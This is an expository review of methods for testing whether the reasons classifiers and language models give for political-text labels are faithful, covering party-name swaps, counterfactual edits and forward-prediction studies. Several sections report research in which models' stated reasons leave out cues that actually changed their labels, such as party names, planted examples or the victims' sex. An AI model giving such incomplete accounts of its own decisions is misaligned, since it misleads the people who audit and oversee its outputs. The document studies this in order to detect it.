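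The improvement is better evidence than a list that looks sensible, because the changes could have made the models worse. But González Silot and colleagues removed whole categories at once, so the improvement does not show that SHAP ranked particular words correctly. They might have made the same changes without SHAP, just as Saynova and colleagues removed party names before they trained anything. A control would compare two versions of the training data, one that replaces the names SHAP ranks highest and one that replaces equally common names it ranks low. The improvement can be attributed to SHAP's ranking only if the first version helps more.

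The words should also be replaced together. Dickinson retrained a classifier of court opinions after removing each of about 18,500 words in turn, and found 78 whose removal seemed to improve predictions of ideology. Their separate gains in F1 added up to 0.107, but removing all 78 at once raised F1 by only 0.008 on the same data. The removals had mostly changed how the same few hundred opinions were classified, so adding up the gains counted those opinions many times.

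An obvious test for a party classifier is to replace politicians' names with a marker such as "PERSON", retrain, and compare accuracy on speeches from the original period and from a later parliament. If accuracy falls on the original speeches but rises on the later ones, the names were useful cues that went out of date, and someone who wants to classify new speeches should remove them. A historian of the Slovenian migration debate might still want to keep "grims" in the explanation, because the left's habit of naming Branko Grims was part of that debate.

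## Can the reasons a language model gives for its own labels be tested?

The classifiers discussed so far output only a label or a probability, so researchers need a separate explanation method to get a reason. A language model such as GPT-4 or Llama can label a speech and also give a self-explanation, its own stated reason for the label. Self-explanations take very little effort to collect, and they can cover features that a ranked list of words can't, such as sarcasm or the structure of an argument.

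### Why a fluent reason is weak evidence

A language model produces both its labels and its reasons by generating likely text. If the label comes first, the reason only has to cite something in the text that fits it, and many political texts contain material that fits more than one label. *Towards Transparent Stance Detection* (Upadhyaya, Nejdl and Fisichella, 2025) gives the example of a post that includes both "I was against Nuclear power" and "nuclear should be in the mix". A model could quote the first phrase to support the label "against" or the second to support "in favour", and either reason would sound sensible.

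Asking for the reason first doesn't solve the problem, because the request can affect the label. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models predict differently when they are also asked for explanations. Suppose a researcher has a model label 10,000 speeches without reasons, and later asks it to label 100 of them again with reasons. Those reasons are given for the second set of labels, so if 15 of the 100 labels have changed, at least 15 of the reasons are for a label the researcher never used.

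To test a reason the model gives for a label, the researcher has to change the text and see what the model does. Readers can't tell whether the reason is right from how convincing it is, since fluent arguments also persuade people of wrong answers.

### Three tests on one speech

Suppose a language model must label speeches as left-wing or right-wing and give a reason. It receives the line "Speaker's party: Social Democrats", followed by the invented sentence "Madam Speaker, this government has also cut support for the unemployed." It answers "left" and gives the reason that the speaker attacks cuts to support for the unemployed. A researcher runs the original and four altered versions 20 times each, with these invented results.

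| Version | Labelled "left" (of 20 runs) |
|---|---|
| Original | 20 |
| "support for the unemployed" becomes "the defence budget" | 7 |
| "Social Democrats" becomes "Conservatives" | 9 |
| No party line, full sentence | 15 |
| Only "cut support for the unemployed" | 14 |

**Changing a feature that the reason cites.** When the complaint is about defence instead of unemployment, the label changes to "right" in 13 runs. This supports the stated reason, but the new words may have caused some of the change, because a complaint about defence cuts is itself a sign of the right. A second replacement with no clear political side, such as "library opening hours", would help separate the two effects. If the label had stayed at "left" in every run, the model might have been relying on something else, or "government has cut" might have been enough by itself to produce that label.

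**Changing a feature that the reason does not mention.** Next, the researcher restores the original sentence and changes only the party. The label becomes "right" in 11 runs. If only one of those 11 reasons mentions the party, the other ten leave out something that affected the label. The original reason is incomplete rather than false, since the first test showed that unemployment mattered too, but the omission would mislead anyone who wants labels based only on what was said.

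**Keeping only the cited words.** The model returns "left" in 20 runs on the full input, 15 when only the party line is removed, and 14 when only the words it cited are kept. Removing the party line accounts for five of the six lost labels, and the words around the cited phrase made little difference, so the fall from 20 to 14 is weak evidence that the cited reason is insufficient. As with annotators' rationales, the baseline is an empty speech. If the model also returns "left" in 14 of 20 runs on an empty speech, the cited words have added nothing.

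Repeated runs are necessary because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If it labels an unchanged speech "left" 80% of the time, two runs will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A researcher who compares one run before a change with one run after it could mistake this disagreement for an effect of the change. The 20 runs also concern only one sentence, so a claim about the model's reasons in general needs many speeches.

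Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that language models can keep predicting a sentiment after every word that expresses it has been removed, because they also use what they learned in training. Parliamentary speeches and manifestos are public, so a model may recognise a famous passage from a fragment and recall who said it. The cited words would then appear sufficient in the third test when they were not. Paraphrasing the speech, or using speeches given after the model's training ended, reduces this risk.

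### Party names in Austrian manifestos

In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) ran the label half of the party test on 200 statements about immigration from Austrian manifestos published between 1986 and 2013. They gave each statement to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, both without a party name and with the name of the Greens, the Social Democrats (SPÖ), the People's Party (ÖVP) or the Freedom Party (FPÖ). For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" became "We Greens stand for…". The models labelled each statement's stance towards immigration as positive, negative or neutral/unclear.

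They ran each version ten times and took the majority label. The Greens' name raised the probability of "positive" by 13.9 percentage points, and the Social Democrats' name by 6.7. The Freedom Party's name raised the probability of "negative" by 17.2 points. Their published coefficients imply a rise from about 42% to 56% for "positive" with the Greens' name, and from about 33% to 50% for "negative" with the Freedom Party's.

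Another version of the statistical model, which accounts for differences between statements, gives a much larger effect of 45.61 points for the Greens. The smaller figure is close to an average over all statements, many of which are so clear that a party name hardly matters. The larger figure is for a statement in the middle of the range, which the language models would probably call neutral if they saw no party name. Party names therefore seem to matter most for less clear statements, where researchers most need a careful reading.

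Human coders show a similar bias. In the original experiment, with ten coders, the Greens' name raised the share of "positive" labels by 22 points, but the names of the two centrist parties had no clear effect. A party name can help a reader work out what a vague sentence means, so using it is not always a mistake. It becomes a problem when the instructions say to judge the statement alone, or when the labels will be used to compare the parties.

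Vallejo Vera and Driggers analysed only the labels. A researcher could also test the reasons by asking for one in every run and counting how often the reason mentions the party when the party name has changed the label. The identical runs show how much the labels vary by chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels were only moderately consistent, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, even though its settings made it as predictable as possible. The two Llama models were almost perfectly consistent. All four models are now old, so the size of the effect may differ in newer models.

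Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, offer a fuller design for measuring changes in the reasons. Their models compared two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older program. The models saw no labels, correct labels, swapped labels, an uninformative badge, or swapped labels followed by the correct ones. One measure takes the cases in which swapped labels left the verdict unchanged and asks how much the reason changed:

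δ = (1 − cos(e₁, e₂)) / 2

Here e₁ and e₂ are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the two reasons, and cos measures how similar they are. A score of 0 means the lists point in the same direction, and 1 means they point in opposite directions. On 1,000 summaries, Tapwal and colleagues found that labels and badges substantially influenced both verdicts and reasons.

If party names replaced these labels, the measure could show that a model describes the same speech as "a defence of workers" under one name and "an attack on public finances" under another. But a stable reason can still misstate what the model relied on. A model that wrote "I relied on the speaker's party" would score badly because its reason would change with the party, while a model that relied on the party but never mentioned it could score perfectly.

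Tapwal and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem. In their procedure, the model writes notes with quotations from the source, cannot edit them afterwards, and scores the summaries from the notes alone. This made the judgements markedly more stable. In a political version, the model would collect quotations from a speech before assigning a label. It should not see the speaker's party at the first step, because the party name could influence which quotations it picks.

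### From hidden hints to whole concepts

Earlier tests planted cues that a model had no good reason to use. According to Tapwal and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) found that models often rely on hidden cues and leave them out of their written reasoning. To test party labels this way, a researcher could put six example speeches in the prompt, all labeled "left". If the model then labels a right-wing speech "left" and cites the speech's concern for families, the stated reason leaves out the influence of the examples.

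In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova and colleagues (2023) inserted words into the text. If an added word changes the label, a faithful reason should mention that word. These insertions can produce odd sentences, so a model may react to the oddness and give a reason that is hard to judge.

Matton and colleagues (2025) changed whole concepts rather than single words. In a speech, this would mean replacing every reference to the unemployed with a reference to pensioners. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report that Matton and colleagues found explanations less faithful on ethical issues and also in larger models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues criticise the method for changing one concept at a time, which can miss combinations. When they applied it to breast cancer data, it produced medically inconsistent patients. Political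 edits can create similar inconsistencies. If an edit changes the speaker's party to the one that leads the government, a speech attacking "this government" makes little sense.

Mayne and colleagues argue that tests with misleading hints become less useful as models improve. If a model ignores the hint, its label doesn't change, and the researcher learns nothing about its reasons. This seems less of a problem when the hint is a party name, because party names carry real information about an ambiguous speech and even a very capable model may use them.

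### Asking the model to change its own label

Instead of writing the altered text themselves, researchers can have the model do it. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested this with ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, on film reviews and on pairs of sentences. The test has three steps:

1. The model labels a text.
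2. It edits the text as little as possible so that its own label should change.
3. It labels the edited text.

Faithfulness here is the share of texts whose label changes after they are edited. It was much higher for larger models (the correlation with model size was 0.87), and each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points. The edited texts mostly stayed close to the originals.

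A changed label shows that the model can predict how it will react to an edit, but not that the edited words produced the first label. A model asked to make the invented sentence right-wing could keep every word and add "We conservatives deserve better." The label would probably change, but the edit wouldn't show why the model labelled the original "left". Larger models may also do well on this test because they are better at writing text that clearly belongs to the other class.

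Kalyvas and colleagues partly address this with a second score, the share of edits that fall on words human annotators had marked as evidence. Larger models also did better on this score, but it measures only plausibility.

In one version of the test, the model had to name the key evidence for its label and then edit that evidence. Its edits were smaller and matched the annotators' marks better than without this step, but they changed the label less often. Kalyvas and colleagues suspect that the named evidence reflects the prompt more than the model's decision process. Smaller edits are also less likely to change a label, so a fairer comparison would use edits of equal size. Still, judging the explanations only by how well they matched human reasons would have favored the prompt that changed fewer labels.

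### Predicting what newer models will do

Mayne and colleagues provide the broadest recent evidence. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using the counterfactual version of forward prediction. The questions came from seven datasets, converted from tables into short descriptions, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each of the 7,000 test pairs consisted of two real cases that differed in at most two features.

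Five other language models acted as observers. Knowing the tested model's answer to the first case, they predicted its answer to the second, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 75% to 82%, for example, the gain is 0.07/0.25, or 28%. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The gain cannot reach 100% for a model that sometimes contradicts itself. When Mayne and colleagues ran models repeatedly, the ceiling was 77.8% for one and 91.0% for another, but the actual gains for these two were only about 35%.

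An explanation could help an observer because it describes the model, or because it describes what any sensible model would consider. To test which, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
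| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations were better than another family's by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. However, another family's explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Those explanations may also be accurate if the models use similar criteria, but most of the gain isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because a model with no access to the original's calculations could produce it.

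In a selection of ten models, between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one example, which resembles the party test, four men would die if a car continued and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. The sex of the victims seems to have affected the choice, but it wasn't part of the stated principle.

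The gain also varied by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. Political labels may be closer to the moral dilemmas, since both involve contested values, but nobody has measured this with party speeches. A researcher could apply the method to manifesto statements by describing each one with a few features, such as topic, position and party, and pairing statements that differ in one or two of them.

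### Consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) object that tests like these measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's labels and reasons with each other and not with the calculation that produced them. Suppose one model identifies the policy in a speech and derives both its label and its reason from that. A second model recalls the label of a similar speech and separately works out which policy would make a good reason. If the two models give the same answers on every version of the speech the researcher tries, they will get the same scores, even though the reason describes only the first model's calculation.

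Whether it is enough to test a model's inputs and outputs depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Swapping the speaker's party shows directly whether the label would change if the speaker belonged to another party. If it does change, a reason that doesn't mention the party is incomplete, whatever happened inside the model. But no number of consistent answers can establish that the model first recognised a welfare policy and then inferred the party, because that claim is about internal steps. A clear failure on these tests is therefore more informative than a pass.

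As Mayne and colleagues describe it, Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure compares how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction and to the explanation. If the party name received half the credit for the label "left" but almost none for the stated reason, the mismatch would be a warning sign. This is also a test of consistency, and it depends on a feature attribution method that may itself be wrong. A mismatch can also be harmless, since a word like "government" may help a model write a grammatical reason without having affected the label.

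Herrewijnen and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that a language model has no access to the process behind its answer when it writes an explanation. Mayne and colleagues' comparison between families is evidence against the strongest form of this view, because a model that couldn't draw on any information about itself should not explain its own answers better than models from other families do. But the advantage is small and could partly come from matching habits of expression rather than knowledge of the decision.

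### Reasons for stance and hyperpartisan labels

Applied work on political text has tested reasons much less thoroughly than these general studies have. Upadhyaya and colleagues' system, IRIS, labels a post as for, against or neutral towards a target such as a politician. Llama 3.1 extracts phrases that might support any of the three stances and summarises qualities of the post's language, such as empathy and absolutism. A ranking model compares the phrases with texts on each side, and the system keeps up to three relevant phrases. A classifier then uses these phrases and the summary to choose the label.

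Plausibility was measured by comparing the phrases with words that annotators had marked in 100 posts. IRIS had an F1 score of 0.859, and Llama had 0.617 when it had to name the best phrase for its own label. IRIS could select several phrases and Llama only one, so some of the difference may come from how much text each returned.

The "faithfulness" score in a second evaluation is based on ratings, which again measure only plausibility. Three master's students rated from 1 to 5 how well the reasons matched the model's true reasoning. The phrases scored 4.36 and the summaries 4.25.

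The final classifier in IRIS never sees the full post, so it has to work from the selected phrases and the summary. But Llama wrote the summary after reading the full post, so a summary that describes the post as hostile may already reveal the stance. On one dataset, the system reached an F1 of 83.06 without the summaries and 85.56 with them, which suggests that the phrases carry most of the information on average. To test a single post, the researcher could keep the summary, replace the phrases with ones from a post with the opposite stance, and see whether the label changes.

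In *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2025) asked models to decide whether news was hyperpartisan (strongly biased towards one side). They prompted the models to take on a particular political leaning, assess sentiment, rhetorical bias, framing and ideology, explain each step, and then give a label. Llama 3.1 did best with this prompt, with an F1 of 0.792 on full articles and 0.757 on headlines.

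RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.865 and 0.850. Across all the tasks, which also included fake news and harmful tweets, Maggini and colleagues call step-by-step prompting "largely suboptimal". They still say the steps let them observe how the model weighs different parts of a text. Their results can't support this, because they scored only the labels and didn't test whether the reasons were faithful or plausible.

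A simple check is to edit the reasoning a model writes before its label and see whether the label changes. Suppose a model writes that an article's framing is biased, then labels the article hyperpartisan. The researcher changes that step to "the framing is balanced", leaves the article as it was, and has the model continue from there. If the label hardly ever changes across such edits, the written assessment of framing probably has little influence on it. If the label does change, this shows only that the model can use the step, since it may just be following the edited text.

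### Explanation or usefulness

Two position papers from 2026 disagree about how much credit language models should get for their reasons. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, discusses models that explain people's decisions rather than their own labels. A political example would be a model that explains why a human coder called a manifesto paragraph populist. Wang separates three achievements. Predicting the coder's label requires accuracy, writing a rationale requires text that readers find sensible, and explaining the decision requires evidence that the account identifies what led the coder to it.

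A model can succeed at the first two and fail at the third. It might predict "populist" from the party's vocabulary and then write a paragraph about hostility to elites, while the coder was reacting to the party's reputation. Wang proposes four requirements for credit as an explanation, which would apply to this case as follows:

- The researcher states what the account is supposed to identify, such as the coder's reaction to the phrase "corrupt elite".
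- The evidence rules out a weaker rival, such as a second model that sees only the paragraph and the label and invents a reason.
- A suitable test supports the account, for instance by giving other coders the paragraph without the phrase.
- The researcher limits the claim to the kind of coder and task that the test covered.

The second requirement is also useful for testing the reasons a model gives for its own labels. Mayne and colleagues compared a model's explanations with this kind of rival by replacing them with another model's. By this standard, their result would support self-explanations somewhat, but far less than the full gain in predictions suggests.

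Herrewijnen and colleagues would put more weight on how people can use a reason. They call self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful" but potentially very useful, for example as arguments for a human decision-maker to examine. Someone who checks political labels could read "the speaker attacks cuts to support for the unemployed", find the passage, and decide whether it justifies the label. The reason can help with this even if it had no part in the model's decision. A second model could generate an argument for the opposite label, so the person sees both arguments.

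They see usefulness as complementary to faithfulness, and write that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is hard to reconcile with their advice to treat reasons as arguments rather than as accounts of the model's reasoning, since a good argument doesn't depend on where it came from. The conflict mostly disappears once the action is specified. People need a reason that fits the speech to correct one label, but they can't repair the labelling system without one that accurately describes the model's reasoning.

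We also need to test whether the reasons are useful, with a study in which coders see them while checking the model's labels. The study should count both the wrong labels coders fix and the correct labels they change to wrong ones. Even if the reasons helped the coders, an auditor who wanted to know whether the labels depend on the speaker's party would still have to change the party in the input and run the model again, because rereading the speech can't reveal an influence that the reason leaves out.
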